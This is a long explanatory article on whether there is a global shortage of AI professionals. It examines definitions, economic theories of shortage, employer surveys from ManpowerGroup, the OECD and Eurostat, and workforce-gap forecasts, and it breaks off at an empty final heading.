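# Global shortages of AI professionals and what drives them

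## What an AI professional is and what counts as a shortage

An AI professional is someone whose job is to build, adapt or run artificial intelligence systems, or to apply them with technical skill. Employers in many countries report that they cannot hire enough such people, and governments have responded with training academies, new degree courses and easier visas. Employers surveyed by the staffing company ManpowerGroup now rank AI skills as the hardest to find. Yet some people with computing degrees cannot find work.

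Americans faced the same puzzle in the 1950s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (1958) recounts that after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, commentators warned that the United States could lose technological parity for lack of scientists and engineers. Meanwhile, a recession was putting some engineers out of work, and demand for new engineering graduates was falling. Economists argued for a decade about whether engineers were in short supply, and most of the tools for judging today's claim of a shortage come from that debate. Using those tools requires first defining which workers are supposed to be missing.

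### Who counts as an AI professional

"AI skills" can mean anything from writing good chatbot prompts to designing chatbots. *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (2025), a study by the think tank interface with the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, offers a workable way to divide that range by sorting workers and jobs into three tiers.

Tier 2 consists of advanced engineers and researchers who work with deep learning (software that learns from data through large networks of simple computing units) and similarly demanding methods. An example is a machine learning engineer who designs new networks and tunes them to run well on specialised chips. Tier 1 consists of software and data professionals who use basic machine learning within a wider job, such as a data scientist who builds a simple model to predict which customers will cancel. Tier 0 consists of people who can use AI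 tools but not build them, such as a marketing specialist who works with an AI-powered analytics platform.

AI professionals are workers in tiers 1 and 2. Tier 0 workers have AI literacy, which a firm can usually teach on the job. Deep learning is harder to teach this way because its advanced skills build on simpler ones that people must master first. Adding the tiers together therefore mixes a problem that a short course might solve with one that takes years of study to solve.

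Tier 1 has no sharp lower boundary. One of interface's examples of a tier 1 vacancy is a data analyst job that requires statistical analysis, regression modelling and data visualisation. A good statistician could have filled that job long before anyone called it AI.

Data-centre technicians are not AI professionals, even when AI companies badly need them. They install and repair servers, and the work is much the same whether a server trains a language model or stores payroll records. General IT staff, such as network administrators and help-desk workers, are not AI professionals either. National counts of information technology workers are therefore a poor guide to the supply of AI professionals, and a shortage of people to build and run data centres is a separate question.

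Even careful publications use "AI talent" for different sets of people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines "AI skills" as the abilities needed to develop AI systems or make advanced use of them, and estimates that about 1% of workers have them. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, uses a different rule, which it explains in *The AI Workforce*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. It counts members as AI engineering talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills on their profile or have ever held an AI job, so an engineer who left the field years ago still counts. LinkedIn's engineering skills also include "Custom GPTs", "AI Productivity" and "AI Strategy", so a marketing manager who has configured a chatbot and lists two of these skills can count too, although the think tank interface would probably put the same person in tier 0.

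Researchers who count jobs instead of people face the same choice. They usually define an AI vacancy as a job advertisement that asks for at least one skill from a list of AI skills. Under this rule, the marketing specialist's job is an AI vacancy. Some researchers require two skills, to exclude jobs that mention AI only in passing. The lists also differ, for example in whether they include data science. Two reports can therefore give very different estimates of the size of the same country's AI workforce, even if neither contains a mistake.

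### Shortage, hiring difficulty, skills gap and mismatch

The word "shortage" is even looser, though economists who use it define it narrowly. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, define an occupational shortage as "a sustained market disequilibrium between supply and demand", meaning that fewer qualified people are willing to work at the going pay than employers want to hire. The pay condition matters a great deal. *How to Define Labour Shortage*, by Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, compares workers to Ferraris and caviar because, in a frictionless market, no buyer who will pay enough runs short of them.

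A hiring difficulty is an employer's report that jobs are hard to fill, whatever the cause. Suppose a hospital offers $60,000 for a machine learning engineer whom a bank would pay $120,000. The hospital will have real difficulty hiring, but that reveals very little about how many engineers there are. Köllő and colleagues found that more than 80% of industrial firms in Hungary complained of shortage while reporting vacancies of barely 2%. They do not dismiss the complaints, since some firms stop advertising jobs they expect never to fill. But they cite research on Russian industry in which the firms that complained of shortage paid less than average and did not respond by raising wages or training more people.

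A skills gap is a lack of skills among people a firm already employs. If a bank's analysts cannot work with the machine learning tools it has bought, the bank has a skills gap even if it has no open jobs. A shortage can lead to a skills gap. *How Useful Is the Concept of Skills Mismatch?* (McGuinness, Pouliakas and Redmond, 2017) notes that firms unable to fill a post may put someone underqualified into it.

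Mismatch means that there are enough workers in total, but they have the wrong skills or are in the wrong places for the open jobs. McGuinness and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover all these problems and the waste of workers' existing abilities. They reviewed European Union policy documents and found that the advice mostly concerned skill gaps and shortages, for which the evidence was relatively thin. Research had documented the opposite problem, people doing jobs beneath their education, far better.

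Mismatch is the easiest explanation for why vacancies and unemployment exist at the same time. Even a healthy labour market has some of both, because employers and job seekers need time to find each other. Both stay higher when information about jobs and candidates is poor, when moving house is expensive, or when job seekers' skills differ from those employers want. An unemployed web developer in one city and an unfilled deep learning post in another are consistent with mismatch, and neither is proof that AI professionals are scarce overall.

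### Pay as evidence

If employers want more workers than they can hire, they should bid against each other, and pay should rise. In *Demand and Supply*, Blank and Stigler (1957) preferred to define a shortage as a situation in which the number of available workers grows more slowly than the number employers want to hire at recent salaries. They tested for this by looking at whether pay had risen relative to pay in other occupations.

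Blank and Stigler applied the test to American engineers and concluded that the supply had been growing more ample up to at least 1955. Between 1929 and 1954 the typical engineering salary fell by about a third relative to the average earnings of full-time employees. By 1951 it had fallen by 40% relative to physicians' incomes. Engineers' pay picked up after the Korean War began in 1950, but between 1950 and 1956 starting salaries for engineering graduates rose only slightly faster than those for graduates in general, by 51.5% against 49.4%.

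They deliberately exclude one popular meaning of "shortage". A government may decide that it needs enough engineers to fight a particular kind of war, and call falling short of that goal a shortage. National AI strategies often contain such goals. A country can miss one even when every employer in it fills every job at the going pay.

Two years later, Kenneth Arrow and William Capron pointed out that the test's result depends on the years chosen. According to Folk (1968), *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, they objected that complaints about a shortage of engineers had begun only after the Korean War, so a quarter-century of falling relative pay was irrelevant. The period in dispute was the brief upturn that Blank and Stigler had treated as minor. Folk's later salary figures went against their conclusion, showing that engineers' relative pay kept rising from 1953 into the 1960s.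 "Blank and Stigler simply published too soon," Folk wrote. The newer data also showed that aeronautical and electrical engineers were persistently scarce while civil, chemical and mining engineers were fairly plentiful. An average over all engineers had concealed this difference, and an average over all AI workers could conceal similar differences within tier 2.

### When pay chases demand

*Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) attributes shortages to the time pay takes to catch up with demand. Employers do not immediately know the right salary, since wage surveys give only wide ranges. Long contracts also hold pay in place, and many firms have salary ceilings that managers may not exceed. So when demand rises, pay rises gradually, and jobs stay open until it catches up.

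In an invented example, employers want to hire 200 − *w* workers when yearly pay is *w* thousand dollars, and *w* workers are available at that pay. The two numbers are equal when *w* = 100, so 100 people work for $100,000 each.

Suppose a new technology arrives and employers want 260 − *w* workers. At the old pay of 100, they want 160 and can find 100, so the gap is 60. Pay of 130 would close it, because 30 more people would take the jobs and employers would drop 30 jobs that are not worth the higher salary. If pay covers only a quarter of the remaining distance each year, there is a real shortage that shrinks over time. Pay reaches 107.5 after one year, when the gap is 45, and about 113 after two years, when the gap is about 34.

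Suppose instead that, from the second year on, employers want 30 more workers each year than the year before at any given pay. Each year, pay still closes a quarter of the gap to the level that would clear the market, but that level keeps rising.

| | Pay, one jump in demand | Gap, one jump | Pay, demand keeps rising | Gap, demand keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pay moves | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
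| End of year 1 | 107.5 | 45 | 107.5 | 45 |
| End of year 2 | 113 | 34 | 117 | 56 |
| End of year 3 | 117 | 25 | 128 | 65 |
| End of year 4 | 121 | 19 | 139 | 71 |
| Many years later | 130 | 0 | rising by 15 a year | close to 90 |

The gap climbs towards 90 and stays there, although pay rises by $15,000 every year. The pay rises alone could be misread as a sign that the market was solving the problem, while the vacancies alone might look like the result of employers refusing to pay. The size of the lasting gap depends on how quickly pay reacts and demand grows. The gap would settle near 30 if pay covered half the distance each year, or if pay still covered only a quarter but demand grew by 10 a year.

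Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, proved a general version for many connected occupations. While demand keeps growing, the gap in each occupation rises towards a fixed limit, and actual pay stays below the pay that would clear the market. Pay also rises in occupations where demand has not grown, because employers replace scarce specialists with their nearest substitutes. If the model fits AI work, a rush to hire tier 2 engineers should also raise the pay of tier 1 data scientists.

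### An employer that is always short

Both of these accounts assume that employers compete for workers. Where they do not, an employer can be permanently short of staff even if demand is not growing and pay is not rising. The usual term for this is monopsony. Araki, Bassanini and colleagues define it, in an OECD study of employers' power over pay, as a situation in which firms can set wages below what workers' productivity would earn in a competitive market.

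Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a single employer faces the whole market. At a salary of *w* thousand dollars, it wants 200 − *w* workers and *w* are available. To attract one more person, it must raise pay for everyone. At 67 employees it pays $67,000 each. A 68th would cost $68,000 in salary plus an extra $1,000 for each of the other 67, or $135,000 in all, but would bring in only about $132,000. So the employer stops at 67. Yet it would hire 133 people at $67,000 if they came, and it may well tell a survey that it cannot find staff. *Monopsony and truck drivers* (2022) calls this an "equilibrium shortage". A 2017 article on the economics site Econlib interprets an interview with a small Indiana manufacturer as showing how such a shortage feels to an employer.

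This is a shortage by the plain definition, since the employer wants more people at the going pay than will accept it. The remedy is different, though. Legal minimum pay of $100,000 would lead the employer to hire 100 people, because holding pay down would no longer save it anything.

Blank and Stigler doubted that monopsony applied to engineers, since the largest private employer had only about 2% of them. More recent work has weakened that argument. Araki and colleagues list two sources of employer power over pay that do not require a few dominant firms: finding another job takes time, and workers value things that particular employers offer, such as a short commute or childcare. They cite a review of 53 studies in which the more rigorous estimates imply that an employer who cuts pay by 10% loses roughly 30% to 40% of its workers. In a competitive market, it would lose them all. The estimates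 imply pay about 22% below what the workers' output is worth, but they cover all sorts of jobs. AI professionals may have more bargaining power than most, since workers who can do their jobs remotely tend to face less concentrated markets.

### Four candidate causes

Four explanations compete for the difficulty that employers report. Each would leave a different pattern in pay, vacancies and graduate numbers.

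| Possible cause | Pay | Vacancies | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education systems produce too few people | High for years, in most places | Open for long, at generous employers as well as mean ones | Flat, despite the attractive pay |
| Demand has grown faster than anyone can train | Rising year after year | Growing quickly, along with employment | Rising, but some years late |
| Employers' own pay and hiring practices | Flat, or low at the firms that complain | Mostly at firms that pay little or ask for a lot | Plentiful, with some out of work |
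| People are in the wrong places | High in some places, low in others | Many in some cities and countries, few elsewhere | Plentiful where jobs are few, and many leave |

The employer explanation covers employers who cannot raise pay as well as those who will not. Folk describes American schools in the 1950s and 1960s that paid every teacher on one scale and so could not offer mathematics teachers more. Industry outbid them, and untrained people taught many of the mathematics classes. A ministry or public hospital that wants a machine learning engineer today can be in much the same position. Employers also change the skills they require. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* (2022) cites research in which higher unemployment alone accounted for up to a quarter of the rise in American employers' skill requirements between 2007 and 2010. This is good evidence that requirements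 respond to how many applicants a firm can choose from, but it comes from the whole labour market in a deep recession, and firms in an AI boom may not behave the same way.

Slow education and fast-growing demand are the hardest pair of causes to tell apart, because both raise pay. Graduate numbers distinguish them only after a delay, because the size of a graduating class reflects what students expected three or four years earlier, as Blank and Stigler observed. A boom in AI jobs therefore raises pay and vacancies first, and the students it attracts reach the job market years later, when demand may have changed.

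## What employers report about hiring and AI skills

Most claims that AI professionals are scarce rest on employer surveys. Researchers ask employers whether jobs are hard to fill, which measures hiring difficulty. They also ask what keeps firms from using AI, and a firm that answers "we lack the skills" is usually describing a skills gap. Journalists and officials often quote both answers as proof of a shortage, although neither question mentions pay.

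### Is it hard to fill jobs?

The staffing company ManpowerGroup runs a much-quoted yearly survey of employers. In October 2025 it interviewed 39,063 employers in 41 countries, and 72% of them reported difficulty filling jobs, according to its press release *Global Talent Shortage Reaches Turning Point as AI Skills Claim Top Spot* (2026). That share covers every kind of job, from hotel cooks to machine learning engineers, so it does not measure a shortage of AI professionals, or even difficulty in hiring them.

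The figures for AI are much lower. ManpowerGroup also asked employers which skills were hardest to find, and 20% named "AI Model & Application Development", roughly the work of tier 1 and tier 2 professionals. AI literacy, a tier 0 skill, scored 19%, as did engineering. Sales and marketing scored 18%, and manufacturing and production 17%, the same as traditional IT and data skills, which came seventh. The top seven skills are within three points of each other, so employers seem to find many skills about equally hard to get.

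The release does not specify whether the 20% is a share of all employers or only of those who reported difficulty. One employer in five has trouble finding AI developers on the first reading, and about one in seven (20% of 72%, or 14%) on the second. ManpowerGroup's *2025 Global Talent Shortage Survey* (2025), the previous round, weakly supports the smaller figure. In that round, 26% of employers did not report difficulty, but no more than 5% answered that none of the listed skills was hard to find. If everyone had answered the skills question, that share should have been much closer to 26%. On either reading, at least 80% of employers did not name AI development.

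ManpowerGroup reported that AI skills had become the hardest to find "for the first time", but AI was not among the answers employers could choose in the 2025 edition. Those answers included IT and data, engineering, and human resources, and IT and data came top with 26%. Employers looking for machine learning engineers presumably chose it. When ManpowerGroup added two AI answers, IT and data dropped by nine points. Part of the rise of AI must therefore be relabelling, but the published figures don't show how much.

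In Britain, the top-ranked AI skill is literacy and confidence in using AI in existing roles, according to ManpowerGroup's *People power tops AI in latest research as UK skills gap declines* (2026). Of the 2,261 British firms covered, 19% named AI as the skill they had most trouble finding. Because this refers to general use of AI, not technical skill, the result provides very little information about AI engineers.

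The shortage of AI development skills stands out in Asia. ManpowerGroup's *AI Skills Emerge as APME's Hardest-to-Find Competencies* (2026) reports that, of 12,193 employers in ten markets in Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, 27% named AI development as hard to find and 26% named AI literacy. Overall, 71% had difficulty hiring, one point below the world average. If the global figure of 20% for AI development is a plain average over employers, the figure for the rest of the world must be about 17%, and AI probably would not have come first there.

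### The rise in difficulty came before the AI boom

ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage* (2026) gives the share of employers reporting difficulty over ten years. The company ran no survey in 2017 or 2020.

| Edition | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers reporting difficulty | 40% | 45% | 54% | 69% | 75% | 77% | 75% | 74% | 72% |

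The share of employers reporting trouble hiring rose 37 points from 2016 to its peak, and 35 of those points came by the 2022 edition of the survey. OpenAI set off the present rush into AI only afterward, when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share then fell five points from 2023 to 2026, while companies spent more on AI every year. Demand for AI professionals therefore does not explain why seven in ten employers report trouble hiring. The biggest jump, of 15 points, came between 2019 and 2021, which fits the upheaval of the pandemic better.

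The shortage of AI professionals could still be growing while the total falls, because they are a tiny part of all hiring. If every employer of machine learning engineers had begun to struggle in 2024 while hotels and warehouses found staff a little more easily, the total would still have fallen. The series therefore can't show whether the shortage of AI professionals is growing or shrinking. The latest figures are also for October 2025, and employers' use of AI has changed a good deal since then.

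### Countries

ManpowerGroup's press release highlights Germany (83%), France (74%) and the United Kingdom (73%) as facing significant shortages, but fifteen countries rank above France in the company's full table, including Slovakia, Greece, Japan and Brazil. India is in the top five at 82%, and ManpowerGroup's page of Indian results, *Global Talent Shortage Survey* (2026), reports an increase from the year before. China has by far the lowest figure, 48%.

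The next table sets some of these results beside those of the previous round.

| Country or territory | October 2024 | October 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 69% | 87% | +18 |
| Greece | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| Japan | 77% | 84% | +7 |
| Germany | 86% | 83% | −3 |
| India | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| Puerto Rico | 53% | 75% | +22 |
| France | 76% | 74% | −2 |
| United Kingdom | 76% | 73% | −3 |
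| United States | 71% | 69% | −2 |
| Hong Kong | 81% | 66% | −15 |
| Finland | 68% | 60% | −8 |
| China | 74% | 48% | −26 |
| All countries surveyed | 74% | 72% | −2 |

Some of the changes are implausibly large. ManpowerGroup interviewed about 950 employers per country on average, and with random samples of that size, chance alone would rarely move a country's figure by more than about four points in a year. The figures for six of the forty countries and territories in both rounds moved by more than ten points. Puerto Rico went from the lowest figure to above average, and China went from average to last. A swing of 26 points within a year looks more like a change in who answered or how they understood the question than a change in hiring conditions. The ranking is therefore a poor basis for deciding which country needs AI workers most.

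Reports also tend to repeat old rankings after the data has changed. HCAMag's *AI skills top list of hardest-to-find capabilities for employers worldwide* (2026), an article in a magazine for personnel managers, says ManpowerGroup consistently places Canadian employers above the global average, but the survey it reports on has Canada at 71%, just below that average.

The share of employers who struggle to find IT and data skills is a better guide to shortages of AI professionals than the share who report any hiring difficulty, and it ranks countries differently. In October 2024, India came first with 42%, followed by Brazil with 39%, Singapore and China with 38% each, and South Africa with 36%. The world figure was 26%. Germany had the highest share reporting any difficulty that year, at 86%, but only 30% of its employers named IT and data skills. China's 38% stands out because China ranked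 last on general hiring difficulty a year later. Together with the 27% for AI development across Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, these figures suggest that technical skills worry employers more in large parts of Asia than in Europe. However, employers answered in many languages, and the data don't correct for how readily people in each country complain.

### Sectors and firm size

ManpowerGroup's sector results for 2026 lie within seven points of each other.

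| Sector | Employers reporting difficulty |
|---|---|
| Information | 75% |
| Hospitality | 74% |
| Public sector, health and social services | 74% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 73% |
| Manufacturing | 72% |
| Construction and real estate | 71% |
| Finance and insurance | 71% |
| Trade and logistics | 69% |
| Utilities and natural resources | 68% |

The ranking of sectors only partly fits a shortage of AI skills. The information sector comes first, but hotels and restaurants are one point behind it, and banks, which compete hard for AI professionals, are below average. In Britain and India, the car industry has the highest figures, at 92% and 94% respectively. Among British car firms, 46% said they lacked engineering skills, and 25% manufacturing and production skills.

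The 2025 edition breaks down the IT and data answer by industry. Information technology firms reported the most trouble finding technical people, with 54% naming those skills, compared with 30% in finance and real estate and 26% overall. In India, the share among information technology firms was 70%. Public bodies and hospitals also report a lot of hiring difficulty, but shortages of nurses and social workers probably account for much of it. A ministry could have severe trouble recruiting a machine learning engineer without it showing up in a total like this.

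The share of employers reporting difficulty hiring rises with firm size, from 64% of those with fewer than ten staff to 75% of those with 1,000 to 4,999. Some of this rise occurs because larger firms tend to have more vacancies. If one vacancy in ten is hard to fill at every firm, an employer with one vacancy has a 10% chance of having a hard one, and an employer with ten has a 65% chance. Given that effect, the answers change surprisingly little above the smallest firms. Difficulty was reported by 72% of employers with 10 to 49 staff and 74% of those with more than 5,000. Respondents may be answering from a general impression of the labour market rather than a count of their open jobs.

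### How far to trust the 72%

ManpowerGroup makes its money by finding and supplying staff, so it benefits when employers believe that staff are scarce. In describing its hiring forecast, which draws on 39,063 employers interviewed in the same month, the company states that it does not recruit respondents from its own customers and that the samples are representative of employers in each country. Its interest is easier to see in its wording. One survey question is what employers are doing "to solve talent shortages", which assumes that shortages exist. The press release refers to a "persistent global talent crisis" in a year when the figure fell for the third time in a row.

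The main question is also flawed. In the 2025 edition it reads "How much difficulty are you having filling roles compared to last year?", which mixes how hard hiring is with whether it has become harder. It also groups an employer who waited an extra fortnight for an accountant with one who gave up on a project for lack of engineers.

The hiring forecast is another reason for caution. Of the 39,063 employers, 40% expected to add staff in the first quarter of 2026, 40% expected no change and 16% expected cuts. If 72% had difficulty filling jobs, at least 32% had difficulty without expecting to add staff. Many of them were probably replacing people who had left, but that is still a large share of employers to report difficulty when they had few extra jobs to fill.

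Germany makes a direct check possible, because two other organisations surveyed its firms in the same autumn.

| Who asked | What they counted | Share of German firms |
|---|---|---|
| ManpowerGroup, October 2025 | Employers reporting difficulty filling jobs | 83% |
| Chambers of commerce, autumn 2025 | Firms that could not fill posts for lack of suitable people | 36% |
| KfW and ifo, October 2025 | Firms whose business suffered from a lack of skilled workers | 25.8% |

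The chambers' figure comes from the *Skilled Labour Report 2025/2026* by DIHK, the national chamber organisation, which surveyed nearly 22,000 companies. The last figure comes from the barometer that KfW Research (2025), part of Germany's state development bank, compiles from surveys by the ifo economic institute.

Much of the gap between ManpowerGroup's 83% and DIHK's 36% comes from firms that were not hiring. DIHK let companies answer that they had no staffing needs, and 48% did. Among the remaining 52%, about 69% reported difficulty, which is far closer to ManpowerGroup's figure but still well below it. DIHK has interests too, since it uses its report to argue for changes to pensions and employers' social contributions. It still reported a modest figure, partly because its survey let firms say they were not looking for anyone.

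The German sources differ more in their trends over time. KfW's figure for the share of firms held back by a lack of skilled workers fell from 49.7% in the summer of 2022 to 31.9% at the end of 2024 and 25.8% in October 2025. The *KfW-ifo Skilled Labour Barometer* (Müller, 2026) puts it at 21% in the spring of 2026. KfW attributes the decline to the weak economy, and DIHK's figure dropped by seven points in a year for much the same reason. ManpowerGroup's German figure fell by three points, from 86% to 83%. The comparison suggests that ManpowerGroup's measure barely responds when employers need fewer people. This may also explain why its 72% figure persisted while hiring cooled, which Fortune (2025) took as support for the idea of "a talent shortage, not a work shortage".

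The survey's most serious omission is pay. ManpowerGroup did not ask the 39,063 employers what salary they were offering or how it compared with competitors' salaries, so an employer that pays badly and one that cannot find anyone at any salary give the same answer. It did ask what employers were doing about their difficulty, and 19% said they were raising wages, while 27% said they were training existing staff. Since 72% reported trouble hiring, at most about a quarter of those employers were raising pay. The others may have already raised it, may already pay well, or may pay too little. The results therefore cannot be used to separate a shortage from the effects of employers' own pay and hiring practices.

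### What keeps firms from using AI?

The most quoted result on barriers to AI is that a lack of skills holds back 40% of employers. It comes from an OECD survey published in *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023). According to the OECD (2024), the survey covered 2,053 firms and 5,334 workers in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

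*AI and skills*, a short OECD brief for policymakers, describes the 40% of employers who reported a lack of skills as an obstacle to adopting AI in two ways. Its summary refers to employers in manufacturing and finance in general, while a later passage refers only to those "who have not yet adopted AI". Both passages call skills the main obstacle. The survey question, which the brief prints under a chart, doesn't support the narrower group or the word "main". Interviewers read every employer a list of possible barriers, including high costs and government regulation, and asked whether each had "ever been a barrier" to adopting AI in the company. The 40% therefore includes employers who had overcome a lack of skills and were already using AI.

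The data are also old. Lane's Korean-language article on the main results, *AI 관련 사용자 및 노동자 대상 OECD 조사의 주요 결과*, dates the survey to January and February 2022, some ten months before ChatGPT appeared. Lane's co-author Broecke has pointed out that the research predates some of the latest developments. At the time, adopting AI often meant building or commissioning a system to spot faulty parts or fraudulent payments. Employers who now give staff chatbot subscriptions need different skills. The 2022 figure is good evidence that skills were a common obstacle to adopting the older kind of AI, but weak evidence about the present. Later work still cites it, including a 2023 OECD chapter by Lassébie on AI and training, so OECD publications that seem to agree are often repeating a single survey.

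A newer statement by the OECD (2026) drew more attention. The June edition of its *Economic Outlook* mentions that firms are starting to have trouble adopting AI because too few workers have digital skills. The remark is half a sentence in a passage on employment, gives no figure, and cites the OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2026, which had not yet come out. "Digital skills" is also a broad term that covers a clerk who can use a spreadsheet. The *Economic Outlook* does have its own data on job vacancies, which grew more in the industries most exposed to AI than in others over the year to April 2026 in most countries with figures, although the United States was an exception. This is a sign of demand for workers in those industries, which include real estate and most of finance, but it is not evidence about AI skills in particular.

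In the Fortune article *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios*, published the day the *Economic Outlook* appeared, Lichtenberg (2026) presented the half-sentence as one of the main findings. Lichtenberg wrote that businesses were struggling to find enough workers capable of using AI, and that the OECD had offered a "data-backed rebuttal" to fears of job losses. The vacancy data support part of that rebuttal, but the claim about skills came with no data.

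### European firms that considered AI

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has the best recent numbers. It surveys enterprises with ten or more staff, excluding finance, farming and mining, and asks those that considered AI but do not use it to give one or more reasons. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), reports the answers for two years.

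| Reason for not using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Worries about data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| AI not useful for the firm | 20.7% | 17.8% |

In 2025, about 20% of European enterprises used AI, 11% had considered it without going ahead, and 69% had done neither. Seven in ten of those that had considered it gave a lack of expertise as a reason for not going ahead, which is roughly 8% of all enterprises. Either percentage could mislead if reported without its denominator.

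The 8% probably understates the skills problem, because Eurostat did not ask the sixty-nine for reasons. Some of them may never have considered AI because nobody on the staff knew enough to suggest it. Others have no use for it. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro-area firms in which smaller companies were more likely to see AI as irrelevant to their business. Firms that used little or no AI named a lack of skills more often than any other barrier, ahead of privacy, ethics and compatibility with their existing systems. Both sources put skills first among the barriers in Europe, and the Eurostat answer hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

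Among European businesses that do not use AI, larger ones cite missing expertise more often. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that 10.5% of all enterprises with 50 to 249 staff and 10.3% of all bigger ones cited it. Since 55% of the bigger firms already use AI, against 30% of the medium-sized ones, this amounts to about 23% of the bigger non-users and 15% of the medium-sized ones. Costs were a less common complaint, cited by between 5% and 6% of firms in each group.

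Denmark, Germany and Finland head Markeviciute's list for medium-sized firms, with 15.4%, 14.6% and 14.0%. Danish and Finnish firms normally lead Europe in using AI, so those countries are unlikely to have the fewest people who understand it. More firms there have got far enough with AI to find out what they lack. In Bulgaria, 72.7% of the firms that considered AI but did not use it blamed missing expertise, slightly more than in the European Union as a whole. Firms that gave this reason make up only 3.6% of all Bulgarian enterprises, less than half the EU share, because so few firms there had considered AI in the first place. The two figures could therefore be used to support opposite conclusions about whether Bulgaria is short of AI skills.

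The two kinds of survey also differ widely on Finland, which is near the top of Eurostat's list for missing AI expertise and near the bottom of ManpowerGroup's for hiring difficulty. The results do not contradict each other, since a firm can lack expertise without having tried to hire any. Eurostat's answer does not distinguish between the tiers, or between a company that advertised for a machine learning engineer for a year and one whose manager looked at some software and found it confusing. More graduates or higher pay might help the first company, while a two-day course might be enough for the second.

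### Small firms and generative AI

Small firms are the least able to hire a specialist. An OECD brief draws on the organisation's survey of small and medium-sized firms about generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or code). More than half of the firms that did not use generative AI cited a lack of skills. Nearly two in five had faced a shortage of workers in the previous two years, and a third reported that their staff lacked skills or experience. The newest data in the brief date from late 2024.

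In the same survey, however, nearly 40% of the firms with a skills gap said that generative AI helped them make up for it, and a quarter of those short of workers said it helped with the shortage. A shop without a copywriter, for example, can use it to draft advertisements, and a workshop without a programmer can use it to write a simple script. If this works, a little AI literacy can close several other gaps in a firm that would otherwise stay open.

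The size of the effect is less certain, because the text of the brief gives the 40% as a share of all small firms with a skills gap, while the note under the chart limits the question to firms that already use generative AI. If a third of the firms with a gap used such tools, 40% of the users would be only about 13% of all firms with a gap. The figure would also leave out firms that tried a chatbot and gave up, making the remaining users look more satisfied. The managers were giving their opinions, and nobody measured whether they hired fewer people or left fewer jobs open. Japanese firms were the most likely to report that generative AI helped, and Japan also ranks near the top of ManpowerGroup's table, so firms may welcome the tools most where staff are hardest to find.

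*Chancen künstlicher Intelligenz für die Deckung des Fachkräftebedarfs* (Schneider, Brink and colleagues, 2026) examines how far AI can meet the need for skilled workers in smaller German companies. Firms currently use AI mainly to take over single tasks, which lightens employees' workload without cutting jobs and can make unfilled posts less of a problem. The researchers expect this relief to be temporary, as firms move towards uses in which people and AI work together and jobs change. Employers would then need people with different qualifications and might have trouble finding them.

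## Forecasts of how many AI workers will be missing

Surveys cover the trouble employers have already had finding AI workers. Forecasts usually give one large number for a future shortage, such as "a million AI workers short by 2030". Forecasters calculate it by estimating how many AI jobs employers will want to fill in a future year and subtracting the number of people they expect will be able to do them.

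### A small difference between two large numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 AI jobs today and 100,000 people who can do them. If the number of jobs grows by 25% a year and the number of workers by 15%, the country will have about 305,000 jobs and 201,000 workers after five years, a gap of 104,000. If the number of workers grows by 20% a year instead, the gap will be 56,000.

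With *J* jobs and *W* workers today, growing at yearly rates *g* and *s*, the gap after *n* years is *J*(1 + *g*)ⁿ − *W*(1 + *s*)ⁿ. Changing one input at a time gives very different forecasts of the gap.

| Assumption | Jobs after five years | Workers after five years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs grow 25% a year, workers 15% | 305,000 | 201,000 | 104,000 |
| Workers grow 20% | 305,000 | 249,000 | 56,000 |
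| Jobs grow 20% | 249,000 | 201,000 | 48,000 |
| Jobs grow 30% | 371,000 | 201,000 | 170,000 |
| Looser definition finds 130,000 workers today | 305,000 | 261,000 | 44,000 |

Modest errors in the totals can do this. If the forecaster in the top row overestimated jobs by 10% and underestimated workers by 10%, the true gap is about 53,000, half the published figure. The subtraction also leaves out rising pay, which narrows the gap in Arrow and Capron's model.

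### Gaps projected for 2027

Bain & Company's *Widening talent gap threatens executives’ AI ambitions* (2025) gives estimates for five countries. The last two columns below are calculated from those estimates.

| Country | AI jobs in 2027 | AI workers in 2027 | Gap | Share of jobs unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 190,000–219,000 | 62,000 | 128,000–157,000 | 67–72% |
| United Kingdom | up to 255,000 | 105,000 | up to 150,000 | up to 59% |
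| United States | over 1.3 million | under 645,000 | over 655,000 | about 50% |
| India | over 2.3 million | about 1.2 million | about 1.1 million | about 48% |
| Australia | up to 146,000 | 84,000 | up to 62,000 | up to 42% |

Bain does not define an AI worker or explain its method in the announcement. For Britain and Australia, it gives only the top of its range of job figures. If the British range were proportionally as wide as the German one, the low estimate would be about 221,000 jobs, and the gap would shrink from 150,000 to 116,000. Bain also switches between "AI jobs" and "job openings". An opening normally means a vacant post, and it would make little sense to compare vacant posts with a whole workforce, most of whom already have jobs.

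KOFA, a German centre that studies shortages of skilled workers, reports in *Digitalisierung braucht mehr als IT* that German employers could not fill 59,967 jobs in "digitalisation occupations" because too few unemployed people were suitably qualified. Electrical trades account for 76% of these jobs. That leaves about 14,000 in all the other occupations in the group, including IT, compared with Bain's forecast of at least 128,000 missing AI professionals.

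The measures differ because KOFA's method misses jobs that firms never advertised, and KOFA warns that the recent fall in its figure does not mean employers need fewer people. But for the forecast to hold, a gap nine times as large would have to open by 2027, and surveys of firms in the country show that hiring is getting easier.

### Who gets counted

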